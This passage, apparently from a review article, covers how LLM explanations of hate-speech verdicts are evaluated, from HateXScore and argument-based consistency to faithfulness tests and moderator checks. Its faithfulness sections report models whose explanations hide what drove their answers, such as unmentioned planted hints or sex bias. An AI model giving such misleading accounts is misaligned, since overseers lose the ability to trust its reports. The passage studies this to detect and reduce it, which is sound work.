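
$$\text{CC} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the verdict is hateful, QF} \ge \tau \text{ and TGI} = 1 \\ 1 & \text{if the verdict is non-hateful, QF} < \tau \text{ and TGI} = 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The final score is the plain average:

$$\text{HateXScore} = \frac{\text{HTC} + \text{QF} + \text{TGI} + \text{CC}}{4}$$

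Hu and Lee set $\tau$ to 0.3 to give credit for quotes that were only partly responsible for the verdict. They tried values from 0.1 to 0.9 and found that the ranking of models stayed similar up to 0.3. The threshold creates a large jump in the score. If an explanation of a hateful verdict names a group, it scores about 0.575 when QF is just below 0.3 and 0.825 when QF is exactly 0.3.

Their worked example is a post that begins "Calling white trash is an insult to styrofoam!" and goes on to call the Klan despicable. The explanation quotes "white trash", describes it as a slur against White people, and concludes that the post is hateful. All four parts are 1, so the score is 1.0. Hu and Lee then spoiled the explanation in two ways:

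- They changed the quote to "white bubble", which isn't in the post. QF fell to 0 and the consistency check failed, so the score was 0.5.
- They restored the quote but removed the reference to White people. TGI fell to 0 and the consistency check failed again, so the score was also 0.5.

A single fault therefore removes half the score, because the consistency check counts it a second time. This makes HateXScore good at catching invented quotes and missing targets, but it also gives this explanation a perfect score for a verdict that many moderators would reject. The dataset labels the post "non-hateful", and the natural reading is that the writer is insulting the Ku Klux Klan. The explanation mentions that the post criticises the Klan but still calls the post hateful.

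### What HateXScore found

Hu and Lee scored seven models on six datasets: HateXplain, Latent Hatred, HASOC, HateCheck (short test sentences), ToxiCN (Chinese) and KOLD (Korean). The table gives each model's average HateXScore. For Gemma 27B on ToxiCN, the published total (0.73) doesn't match the average of its four published parts (0.77), so the table uses the average of the parts.

| Model | HateXplain | Latent Hatred | HASOC | HateCheck | ToxiCN | KOLD |
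|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Llama 8B | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Gemma 9B | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.41 |

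On the English datasets, nearly every explanation got full marks for stating a conclusion because the prompt asked for one, so the differences in score come from the other parts. Mistral 7B labelled 85% of the HateCheck sentences correctly, but its QF was only 0.16, so the words it quoted usually had little to do with its verdict. Larger models didn't always explain better. Gemma 27B was more accurate than Gemma 9B on HateXplain, but its explanations scored slightly lower.

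To compare HateXScore with human judgement, three people with experience in hate speech moderation assessed 600 of GPT-4o's explanations, half of them for hateful texts. They judged whether the quoted words mattered and whether the explanation named the right group. Their Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among several raters, was 0.758 for quotes and 0.731 for groups. Adding HateXScore as a fourth rater raised the figures to 0.783 and 0.746, so it agreed with the three people about as well as they agreed with each other.

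The annotators also gave their own verdicts. When GPT-4o's verdict conflicted with the dataset label, they agreed with the model in 74.8% of cases where the HateXScore was above 0.5 and in 22.7% of cases where it was lower. Hu and Lee suggest using high scores to find doubtful labels for people to review, which seems reasonable.

It is less clear that a high score means the model was right. The annotators gave their verdicts after reading the model's explanation, so the better explanations may have persuaded them. A second group that saw only the posts would have shown whether this happened. Also, when the verdict is that a post is hateful, the explanation can score above 0.5 just by stating the conclusion, naming a listed group in connection with the hateful content, and quoting words that have some effect on the probability.

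### HateXScore on benign verdicts

The printed equations don't work well for benign verdicts. If a model classifies a post as non-hateful and quotes a harmless phrase, blanking out the phrase changes nothing, so $d = 0$ and QF is 1. But the consistency check for benign verdicts requires QF to be below 0.3, so a good quote makes the explanation fail the check.

The table applies the equations to four explanations of a benign verdict, each of which states its conclusion.

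| What the explanation does | QF | TGI | CC | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes harmless words, names no group | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Quotes nothing, names no group | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Quotes harmless words, names a group | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Quotes words that make the post benign ($d = 0.9$), names no group | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0.53 |

An explanation with a suitable quote thus scores no better than one without any quote. The maximum is 0.75, and an explanation can reach it only by naming a protected group, which the consistency check treats as a fault. The last row describes a sentence like "I don't hate immigrants". Removing "don't", the best evidence that the sentence is benign, would change the verdict, and QF is low for that reason. Hu and Lee more sensibly asked the annotators for a quote that affects the verdict, whether the verdict is hateful or not.

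The consistency check was probably meant to compare $d$ with the threshold, because Hu and Lee write that a benign verdict should generally lack "causal evidence". That change would raise the first row to 0.75 but wouldn't raise the maximum, since TGI rewards naming a group and the consistency check would still penalise it.

The published averages suggest that the software follows different rules from the printed equations. In a second run with two demonstrations, GPT-4o had an accuracy of 0.504 on HASOC and an F1 of 0.057 for hateful posts, which together imply that it called about 98% of the posts non-hateful. Under the printed equations, its average HateXScore could not have exceeded about 0.76, but Hu and Lee report 0.933. They also report that 85% of the explanations got credit for naming a group and 99.6% passed the consistency check. The equations make these figures impossible for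 a model that called so many posts non-hateful.

One of their examples of a hateful verdict doesn't fit the equations either. Gemma 9B's explanation of the post "hate white people." quotes the entire post, so it should get a QF of 0 and a total of 0.5, but the published score is 1.0.

The software may well give more sensible scores than the equations, but anyone who implements HateXScore from the paper should test it on benign posts first and report results for the two verdicts separately. F1 is also worth reporting, because on HASOC GPT-4o got one of its best HateXScore results while missing nearly every hateful post.

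### Argument-based Consistency

HateXScore looks for particular ingredients in an explanation. Mothilal and colleagues were more interested in whether a model's reasons support its verdict, and whether the model stands by them. Their method, Argument-based Consistency, uses three stages of prompts:

1. Justify: the model decides whether a text is toxic and lists its reasons.
2. Uphold the reasons: the model receives the text and its full list, and answers whether the verdict needs any further reasons. One prompt asks about unused information in the text, and another about outside knowledge.
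3. Uphold the stance: if the verdict was "toxic", the model receives one reason at a time and answers whether it is enough. If the verdict was "non-toxic", the model receives the list with one reason missing and answers whether it needs another.

Every prompt starts a new conversation, so the model has no memory of having written the reasons. The answers show how far the explanation meets five conditions:

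- Relevance without redundancy: the reasons concern the text and don't repeat each other.
- Internal completeness: they leave no important information in the text unused.
- External completeness: they need no further outside knowledge.
- Individual sufficiency: each reason for a toxic verdict is enough by itself.
- Individual necessity: a non-toxic verdict needs every one of its reasons.

The scores depend on how confidently the model writes. For a reason $r$ made up of tokens $z_1, z_2, \dots$ and written in answer to a prompt $x$, the confidence is

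$$C(r, x) = \exp\Big(\sum_i w_i \log p(z_i \mid r_{<i}, x)\Big), \qquad w_i = \frac{S(z_i, r)}{\sum_k S(z_k, r)}$$

Here $p(z_i \mid r_{<i}, x)$ is the probability the model gave a token after writing the previous ones. $S(z_i, r)$ is 1 minus the similarity between the reason with that token and the reason without it, so tokens that matter more to the meaning get more weight. If a reason had two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, and the second had three quarters of the weight, the confidence would be $0.9^{0.25} \times 0.4^{0.75} \approx 0.49$. With equal weights it would be 0.60.

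The sufficiency score shows how the method uses this number:

$$\text{RS} = w \cdot C(Y) \cdot (1 - I)$$

$Y$ is the model's answer about whether the single reason is enough. The factor $w$ is 1 if the answer is yes, 0.5 if the model is doubtful and 0.1 if the answer is no. $I$ is high when the model adds new reasons confidently, so a model that answers "yes, this is enough" and then continues the list loses much of its score. The necessity score, by contrast, is high when the model answers that a reason is missing and supplies one similar to the one the researchers removed.

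### How four models did

The largest model, Llama-70B, scored highest for the strength of its reasons in the first stage, at about 0.70 compared with 0.54 to 0.61 for the others. Confidence makes up 80% of this score, so it is a poor measure of whether the reasons are good. Llama-70B was also the only model that reliably stood by its full list in the second stage.

All four models had trouble with single reasons. The table gives the range over five datasets.

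| Model | One reason is enough (toxic verdicts) | The missing reason is needed (non-toxic verdicts) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B | 8–30% | 1–9% |
| Llama-8B | 73–81% | 12–28% |
| Llama-3B | 1–3% | 5–7% |
| Ministral-8B | 0% | 44–73% |

Ministral-8B scores well in the last column only because it nearly always asked for more reasons. A model that always answered "more" would get 0% in the first column and 100% in the second, and one that always answered "enough" would get the reverse. Llama-8B leaned towards "enough", though it usually added reasons anyway. Neither model seems to have treated the two verdicts differently, so the columns are only useful together.

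Llama-70B's answers are harder to interpret. After a toxic verdict, it usually answered that one reason wasn't enough. After a non-toxic verdict, it nearly always answered that the list was complete even with a reason missing. Mothilal and colleagues treat both as failures, but a model may reasonably take "sufficient" to mean "complete" and answer that a single reason leaves something out. If two reasons on a list overlap, it is also correct to answer that the list is complete without one of them.

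The choice of texts also limits the test of explanations for non-toxic verdicts. Mothilal and colleagues used only texts that annotators had labelled toxic or, in datasets with toxicity scores instead of fixed labels, texts rated mildly or highly toxic. Most non-toxic verdicts therefore contradicted the dataset. The models were often explaining a doubtful verdict, and their explanations for clearly harmless texts might be better.

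Nobody has compared these scores with human judgements of the same explanations. In one check, Mothilal and colleagues swapped reasons between texts, and the score for relevant support fell by 17%, as it should. But they had also halved the confidence of the swapped reasons by hand, which caused part of the drop. The method needs token probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide. It also doesn't check whether the reasons are true, so a model can consistently give a false reason and still score well.

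### Does one reason suffice?

The conditions on single reasons follow from a simple view of toxicity. If $H_1, H_2, \dots, H_n$ are the ways in which a text could do harm, then

$$\text{toxic} = H_1 \lor H_2 \lor \dots \lor H_n, \qquad \text{non-toxic} = \lnot H_1 \land \lnot H_2 \land \dots \land \lnot H_n$$

Here $\lor$ means "or", $\land$ means "and", and $\lnot$ means "not". Mothilal and colleagues defend this view on safety grounds. If a text had to contain several kinds of harm to count as toxic, a personal attack without discrimination could pass as non-toxic.

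This is convincing for kinds of harm, but the items on a model's list are often smaller. For the sentence "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women", a model might list as reasons that it concerns women and that it assumes standards would have to fall. Neither is enough alone, since plenty of harmless sentences mention women or falling standards. The harm comes from connecting the two, so a model that answers "not sufficient" to either reason is correct.

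Many definitions of hate speech require such a combination. Under the definition that Wang and colleagues used, a text must attack somebody because of an identity factor. Likewise, a hateful verdict passes HateXScore's consistency check only with both an effective quote and a target group. But an explanation that gave the attack and the group as separate reasons could satisfy HateXScore and still fail the sufficiency condition.

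The condition for benign verdicts is also too strict if it applies to every item on a list, because the explanation would then have to give a reason for every kind of harm that the text doesn't contain. The only suspicious word in "How do I kill a Python process?" is "kill", which is harmless here because a process is a running program. A model could truthfully add that the request contains no slurs and threatens nobody, but the explanation doesn't need those statements.

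A better test for an explanation of why a text is benign would start from what makes the text look harmful. In the "maybe ban the nazis" tweet, this is the mention of Nazis and the dismissive tone towards whoever complained. An explanation should quote both and explain why neither is an attack on a protected group. GPT-3's short answer for "non-hateful" would get only partial credit, because it covers the Nazis but not the person who complained.

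## Testing whether the explanation reflects the model's decision

An explanation can score well on text quality and still misstate why the model chose its label. This concern applies to self-explanations and to steps that a model writes before a label, but not to labels that the prompt assigned, as in Wang and colleagues' why-questions, because the model didn't choose them.

Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, call an explanation incomplete if it omits something that influenced the answer, and unsound if it cites something that didn't. Suppose a model labels "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women" harmful because the sentence assumes that women are less qualified. If the model wouldn't label the same sentence about men harmful, the explanation is incomplete, because it omits that the label depended on the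 sex of the people mentioned. If the model labels every sentence that mentions hiring women harmful, the explanation is unsound, because the assumption about qualifications didn't affect the label.

A model may write reasoning steps before a label without the label depending on them. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes how Lanham and colleagues tested for this on Claude models in 2023 by cutting the reasoning short, inserting mistakes or paraphrasing it, and checking whether the answer changed. How much the answer depended on the steps varied substantially from task to task. Sometimes a mismatch is visible without an experiment, as when a model that Nghiem and colleagues trained argued that a post was hate speech and then labelled it "Normal".

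### Removing or changing what the explanation names

The most direct test edits the text according to the explanation:

1. Ask the model for a label and for the words that decided it.
2. Remove or replace those words.
3. Give the model the edited text in a new conversation and ask for the label again.
4. If the label changes, count the explanation as faithful.

HateXScore uses a version of this test when it blanks out quoted words. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka, 2025) applies the test to three kinds of explanation. If a model labels "I hate waking up early" negative, it can explain the label by listing "hate" as the deciding word, returning the sentence with "hate" blanked out, or rewriting the sentence so that the label flips ("I love waking up early"). On tweets with a positive or negative mood,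 removing the word that Tulu-2 13B listed changed its label only 14% of the time, while its one-word rewrites changed the label 30% of the time.

These figures are low partly because many sentences contain several clues, and no single word decides the label. When Doi and colleagues blanked out each word in turn, even the most influential word changed the smaller 7B model's label in only 34% of a sample of tweets. Blanking out the word that the model itself chose changed the label in 12%, which is poor, but the realistic maximum was about 34%. Harmful texts have the same problem, since a post with two slurs is still hateful after one is removed. A changed label is therefore good evidence that the words mattered, but an unchanged one is weaker evidence that they didn't.

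Editing the input can also uncover influences that the explanation omits. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse. It chose the 26-year-old woman over the 54-year-old man in 74% of 100 runs. When they swapped only the sexes, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, in 70%. Its explanations often mentioned skills and age, but never sex.

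The method compares two numbers for each concept $c$ in a text. One is the concept's actual effect on the answers. Luo and colleagues measure it as the distance between the model's answers to the original text $x$ and to the text $x_c$ in which the concept has changed:

$$\text{CE}(c) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y \left| p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x_c) \right|$$

The other number is the share of explanations that give the concept as a reason for the answer. In the nurse example, the effect of sex is ½(|0.26 − 0.70| + |0.74 − 0.30|) = 0.44 and the share is 0. The faithfulness score is the correlation between effect and share across all concepts. It is high when explanations mention concepts with large effects more often than those with small effects.

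Matton and colleagues also found that, on a set of questions about social bias, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave explanations that hid the influence of safety measures. Similarly, a model that flags a post as harmful because it was trained to be cautious may well cite something in the post as the reason.

### Planting a cue

Planted-cue tests check whether a model's explanation omits an influence deliberately added to the prompt. Young credits Turpin and colleagues with introducing the method in 2023, using prompts that hinted at an answer through its position in the list or a supposed expert's opinion. The hints shifted the models' answers, but the models didn't mention them in their step-by-step reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1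 in 39%.

Young extended the test to 12 open reasoning models and 498 multiple-choice questions. The procedure has four steps:

1. Ask the question without a hint and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option.
3. Keep the cases in which the answer changed to the hinted option.
4. Count how often the reasoning in those cases acknowledges the hint.

A hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The share of these in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained very little of the difference, and the kind of hint mattered more. The table gives results for two ways of counting acknowledgements.

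| What the hint told the model | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Keyword rules, then three model judges |
|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unauthorised access to the answer key revealed this answer | 79.4% | 88.4% |

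The two columns differ most for the professor hint. The keyword rules accepted any reasoning that reported the professor's opinion, while Claude had to judge whether the reasoning depended on it. A model that writes "the professor believes B, but let me check" and then argues for B has mentioned the hint without acknowledging its influence. The choice of whether to count such cases can change the result by more than 40 percentage points. Different ways of counting may be one reason DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in Chen and colleagues', though Young's hints were also more explicit.

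By a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning and in none of its answers. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement, but final answers are short, and a model may leave out most of what it considered. Either way, a moderator who reads only the explanation in the final answer could miss an influence that appears in the reasoning.

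Telling a model to ignore a cue can make it less likely to mention the cue when the cue still influences its answer. Luo and colleagues told two models to disregard any opinion the user had expressed. Adjusted for changes that happen by chance, the rate at which Qwen3.5-9B mentioned a hint that had influenced it fell from 22.5% to 1.9%, and Gemma-4-12B's rate fell from 12% to 0. A platform that adds "ignore how many users reported this post" to its prompt can't assume that the model's explanation will mention the reports if they influence its decision anyway.

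The first of two objections to planted-cue tests comes from *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), which argues that an explanation that omits a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful, since no explanation can include everything. In 16 samples of Gemma 3 4B's reasoning per question, the hint from a professor came up at least once in close to 90% of cases. Two other models stayed below 50%, and taking more samples hardly increased mentions of hints in metadata or in a visual pattern. The objection is fair, but it gives little reassurance to a moderator, who normally sees only one explanation.

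Mayne and colleagues object that the test will stop working as models improve, because better models follow misleading cues less often, leaving researchers fewer cases to examine. That has not yet happened with the open models in Young's study, where hints changed between 20% and 45% of answers, depending on the model.

### Predicting the model's other answers

Mayne and colleagues prefer a test that doesn't rely on tricking the model. If an explanation gives the real grounds for a decision, it should help an observer predict the model's decisions in similar cases, a property researchers call simulatability. Suppose a model's explanation for flagging a post is that the post compares a religious group to animals. An observer who trusts that explanation would predict that the model also flags the comparison when it is about another religion, but not when it is about the fans of a football club.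 *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes forward simulation, in which the observer predicts the model's answer to the original text, from counterfactual simulation, in which the observer predicts its answer to an altered text. Counterfactual simulation suits self-explanations better because they usually reveal the original answer.

The observer predicts once without the explanation and once with it. Mayne and colleagues divide the improvement by the largest improvement that was possible:

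$$\text{Normalised gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

If an explanation raises the observer's accuracy from 70% to 79%, the observer's error rate falls from 30% to 21%. The explanation has corrected 9 of every 30 errors, so the gain is 0.09/0.30 = 30%. A rise from 90% to 93% is also a gain of 30%. If accuracy falls from 70% to 64%, the gain is −20%, and the explanation has misled the observer.

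In a February 2026 study, Mayne and colleagues turned seven public datasets into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon resign. They paired each of 7,000 questions with a real case from the same dataset that differed in at most two features, and had 18 models answer and explain their answers. Five models, including some of the 18, acted as observers.

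Explanations from all 18 models raised the observers' accuracy on average, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a normalised gain of 11.0% to 36.5%. Explanations improved with model size throughout the Qwen 3 family and tended to improve in Gemma 3, but the commercial models showed no clear trend. The researchers suggest that size matters only up to a modest level of ability.

The table compares the gain from a model's own explanations with the gain from explanations by an outside model that gave the same answer. The gains are averages for the top three models in each family. The last two columns show how often all five observers made the wrong prediction after seeing an explanation, for a smaller and a larger model in the family.

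| Family | Own explanations | Outside explanations | Misled all observers: smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 15.1% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 12.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 8.4% | 7.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 8.8% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 5.8% | 7.8% |

A model's own explanations were consistently better than other explanations of the same answer, but only by 2 to 4 percentage points. This suggests some self-knowledge, though any competent explanation would have provided most of the benefit. An explanation can therefore help an observer predict a model without using information available only to that model.

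None of the datasets concerned harmful text. The gain was 42.8% on diabetes cases but only 6.0% on moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit. Judging whether a post is hateful is probably more like the moral dilemmas, so the averages may overstate the gain for judgments about harmful text.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had both human users and model judges predict a model's answers before and after seeing its explanations. Mayne and colleagues describe the results as positive.

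The outcome also depends heavily on which cases the observer predicts. Luo and colleagues used the same formula on questions where a planted hint had swayed the answer. The gain was −19% for Gemma-4-12B and −8% for Qwen3.5-9B, although the second figure could be due to chance. Predictions may have got worse because an explanation that omits the hint gives the observer a false reason for the answer. Together the two studies suggest that explanations help observers predict ordinary cases but make predictions worse when something hidden decided the answer.

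Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for hidden causes in ordinary use instead of planting them. They searched models' answers to real user prompts for odd behaviour, then edited the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a programming function in 26 of 30 runs. The error appeared in 1 of 30 runs when they renamed the function's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", which showed that the original names had misled the model.

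The researchers also tested whether a model has special insight into such causes in its own behaviour. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models to predict whether an edit would change a model's behaviour. Each learned to predict both itself and the other, and neither was better at predicting itself. This seems to conflict with Mayne and colleagues' evidence of self-knowledge, but Mayne and colleagues compared explanations that models wrote without special training, and the advantage they found was so small that a test on two models of this size could miss it.

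### Comparing the explanation with internal activity

All the tests so far use only the model's inputs and outputs, while *NeuroFaith* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) also uses its internal activity. The method extracts the concepts that an explanation names, checks each one against this activity, and scores the explanation by the share of concepts that pass.

One experiment used questions that need two steps. To name the home country of the director of the film *Persona*, a model has to get from the film to Ingmar Bergman, then to Sweden. If the explanation names Bergman, the researchers look for him in the model's internal states, using a tool that translates those states into words. For Gemma 2 27B, they found the person or thing named in the explanation 69% of the time when the answer was right and 60% when it was wrong. For the 2-billion-parameter version,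 the figures were 48% and 58%.

This search shows that a concept was present, but not that the model used it. The second experiment gives stronger evidence. Four models sorted news articles and legal clauses by topic, and the researchers weakened the model's internal representation of each concept named in its explanation to see whether the probability of the chosen label changed. On the news articles, 96% of the concepts that Gemma 2 9B named for its correct labels had an effect, compared with 74% for the 27B version and 55% for the 2B version. Larger models therefore don't necessarily give more faithful explanations.

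Bhan and colleagues also trained a simple detector to recognise unfaithful explanations from the model's internal activity, with F1 scores between 61% and 75%. Shifting this activity in the direction of faithfulness turned 8% to 11% of the unfaithful explanations on the two-step questions into faithful ones.

NeuroFaith checks only the concepts that an explanation mentions, so it can detect a stated reason that had no effect but not an influence that the explanation omits, such as the sex of the nurse. It also requires access to a model's internals, which rules out most commercial models. For classification, it needs a list of concepts prepared in advance. To test harm verdicts, somebody would have to define concepts such as "compares people to animals" and collect examples of each.

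Internal evidence can also be hard to use. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 three tools that read a model's internal activity and asked it to predict which prompt edits would change the model's behaviour. None of the tools improved its predictions. The tools' output usually covered both the cause and the behaviour, but almost never connected them.

### Training models to explain themselves faithfully

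Whether an explanation is faithful depends on what influenced the particular model. This makes training for faithfulness difficult, because nobody can write the correct explanations in advance.

Doi and colleagues avoided this problem in their December 2025 study by first finding the word in each text whose removal most lowered the probability of the model's own label. They then trained the model on 50,000 explanations that named those words. On tweets, the share of faithful explanations from the 13B model rose from 14% to 26% for listed words, from 11% to 20% for blanked-out sentences and from 30% to 60% for rewrites. Training the model on correct labels instead brought no comparable gain.

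Some of this ability carried over to other tasks and texts. A model trained only to list words also got better at rewriting sentences, and training on tweets slightly improved its word lists for news articles. However, a few scores fell. The test is also narrow because the explanations are mostly single words, which are too short to explain what a post implies, as a moderator would need.

In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (July 2026), Cheah, Siegel and colleagues worked with full sentences and trained the model with rewards. They inserted a word or a hint into a question and recorded whether the model's answer changed. For example, one question says that Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model has to choose a motive. Adding "secretly" might change the answer from being helpful to taking credit. The model earned a reward if its explanation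 mentioned an insertion that had changed its answer, or left out one that hadn't.

The researchers measured success as the correlation between whether an insertion changed the model's answer and whether the model mentioned it, on data in which half the insertions had changed the answer. A model that always or never mentions the insertion scores 0. One that mentions 80% of the influential insertions and 20% of the others scores 0.6. Before training, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, both with 8 billion parameters, scored close to 0. After training, Llama 3.1 scored 0.536 for inserted words and 0.664 for hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", while Qwen3 scored 0.404 for words and 0.607 for hints.

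The models also did well on new datasets, but training on one kind of insertion helped little with the other. The best such result was 0.178, for a Llama model trained on random words and tested on hints. A platform that trained a model to disclose the influence of user reports therefore couldn't rely on it to disclose the influence of a username.

The scores call for some caution. The paper's figures for hints are identical to those it gives for a separate experiment, in which the models only answered yes or no to whether an insertion had changed their answer, so one set may be a copying error. The researchers also determined what influenced the answers only before training, so, as they acknowledge, some of the gain may come from changes in the models' decisions. The trained models wrote shorter explanations too, which lowers the risk of mentioning something irrelevant but gives the reader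 less information.

Karvonen and colleagues trained models to write open-ended explanations of their own behaviour, with less encouraging results. On new cases, the explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong.

Users who can't retrain a model can change its input. In Luo and colleagues' method, a model is prompted for an answer and an explanation, a second model deletes every part of the question that wasn't credited in the explanation, and the first model answers the edited question in a new conversation, so influences omitted from the explanation can no longer affect the final answer. On questions with planted hints, the correlation between the actual effect of each part of the question and how often it was credited in explanations rose from 0.27 to 0.87 for Qwen3.5-9B and from 0.34 to 0.92 for Gemma-4-12B.

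The method is better suited to information that accompanies a post than to the post's text. A moderator could remove a username or a count of user reports that the explanation never mentions. Deleting parts of the text is riskier. If the explanation doesn't mention the word "don't" in "I don't hate immigrants", the moderator would delete that word and reverse the post's meaning.

### The dispute over the tests

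In their July 2026 position paper, Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that existing tests of faithfulness don't suit self-explanations. Their argument has several parts:

- Models can give different answers and explanations to the same prompt, so a label that changes after an edit might have changed anyway.
- Tiny changes in wording, even a missing comma, can alter an answer. A changed label may therefore have nothing to do with the meaning of the edited words.
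- Models can answer without the evidence. Some still assign a mood to a text after researchers have removed every word that expresses one.
- Edited texts can look unnatural, which may cause a refusal or give the model clues that it wouldn't have in ordinary use.
- A test of faithfulness has to separate the decision from the explanation, but a request to explain can change the decision.

These points weaken tests that remove a word once and compare two single answers the most. Doi and colleagues' test does this, although their models always chose the most likely next word, which removes most of the random variation. Young's procedure also compares single answers. The problem of missing evidence is more ambiguous because, as Herrewijnen and colleagues point out, a model keeping its label after the words it cited are removed can be a sign that its explanation was unfaithful.

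Random variation in a model's answers need not invalidate the test, because researchers can measure it. Mayne and colleagues had two models answer the same questions repeatedly, then calculated the gain that an observer would achieve by always knowing the most likely answer. For Qwen3-32B, this gain was 77.8%, compared with 35.6% from explanations. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 91.0% and 34.9%. Variation between runs therefore accounts for about a third of Qwen's shortfall from 100% and a seventh of Gemma's. Most of the shortfall has other causes, likely including weak explanations.

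Mayne and colleagues also avoided artificial edits by comparing real cases, and their conclusions held when they varied the prompts. Herrewijnen and colleagues explicitly leave simulatability out of their discussion, so their argument doesn't refute the best positive evidence, but it limits what that evidence shows. The explanations helped observers predict the answers models gave when they also had to explain themselves, and the same models might decide differently when asked only for a label.

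Herrewijnen and colleagues would rather judge explanations by whether they help people make good decisions. But they write that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so their proposal still needs some test of faithfulness. It is more practical to fix the faithfulness tests by repeating each prompt, using natural edits and adding a control.

### Checking a harm verdict

A user can run a small version of these tests on any model, without access to its internals.

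**Rerunning the prompt** at least ten times, each time in a new conversation, shows whether the verdict and the explanation are stable. If the verdict is "hateful" in six runs and "not hateful" in four, no single explanation can account for both, and a person should review the post. If the verdict is stable but the reasons vary, the reasons are doubtful. Karvonen and colleagues' thresholds are a sensible guide for the edits that follow. They counted an edit as effective if it changed how often a behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if the change was 15 points or less.

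One test is to replace the words the explanation quotes with natural alternatives instead of blanks, after writing down what the explanation predicts. Suppose a model calls the tweet "maybe ban the nazis before u wanna worry about me tweeting something" hateful. The table shows what two possible explanations predict.

| Edit | "It plays down Nazism" | "It belittles whoever complained" |
|---|---|---|
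| Change "nazis" to "spammers" | Verdict changes | Verdict stays |
| Shorten the tweet to "maybe ban the nazis" | Verdict stays | Verdict changes |
| Change "u" to "you" | Verdict stays | Verdict stays |

The last edit, correcting the spelling, is a control. If it changes the verdict, the model is sensitive to surface details, and the other edits are weak evidence. If the explanation is that the tweet belittles whoever complained, but the verdict changes only when "nazis" is removed, the explanation has left out the word that changed the verdict. Scenario prompts, which ask who would write such a post and when, can suggest other edits to try.

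One way to test an explanation is to swap the group named in the text, for example by changing "women" to "men" in "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women". If the model says it flagged the sentence for assuming that a group is less able, it should flag both versions. If it flags only the sentence about women, there may be a good reason, such as a history of discrimination, but the explanation should have included it. Both groups need the same status under the platform's rules. Changing "women" to "spammers" should change the verdict, so it wouldn't test the explanation.

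**The user can compare answers with and without the request to explain** by running the prompt ten times with an instruction to give only the verdict and ten times with the request for reasons. If "hateful" appears in nine runs of one set and four of the other, the request has probably changed the decision, and the explanations don't apply to the verdicts the platform gets when it asks for labels alone. To keep the request from affecting the verdict, the user can ask for the label first and for the reasons in a follow-up message, as Doi and colleagues did. The edits are still necessary, because the model explains its own label much as it would explain one assigned to it.

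## How the three prompts compare on hateful and non-hateful tweets

An explanation can change a reader's mind even when the model was given the label and so made no decision that the explanation could faithfully describe. In 2023, Wang and colleagues measured how often this happened by showing people GPT-3's answers to why-questions, step-by-step prompts and context questions about the same tweets. Their study is the most direct comparison of the three prompts. GPT-3 is long superseded, so its scores are a poor guide to what a current model would write. The results on how readers reacted should stay relevant longer, since people have changed less than models.

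### One tweet per rater

The researchers took 100 tweets from HateXplain, leaving out posts labelled "offensive". A majority of the dataset's three annotators had labelled 50 of these tweets hateful and the other 50 normal, or non-hateful. In each group, the annotators were unanimous on 25 tweets and split two to one on the other 25.

Each tweet appeared in eight conditions. One group of participants saw the tweet alone. Three groups saw short answers to the why question, with reasons for "hateful", "non-hateful" or both side by side. Three more saw step-by-step versions of these answers, and the last group saw the answer to the context question.

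Three different people rated each of the 100 tweets in each of the 8 conditions, for a total of 2,400 ratings. The study had 2,400 participants, so each person rated just one tweet. This meant that seeing one explanation couldn't affect how a person rated another, but the researchers also couldn't correct for people who would call any tweet hateful.

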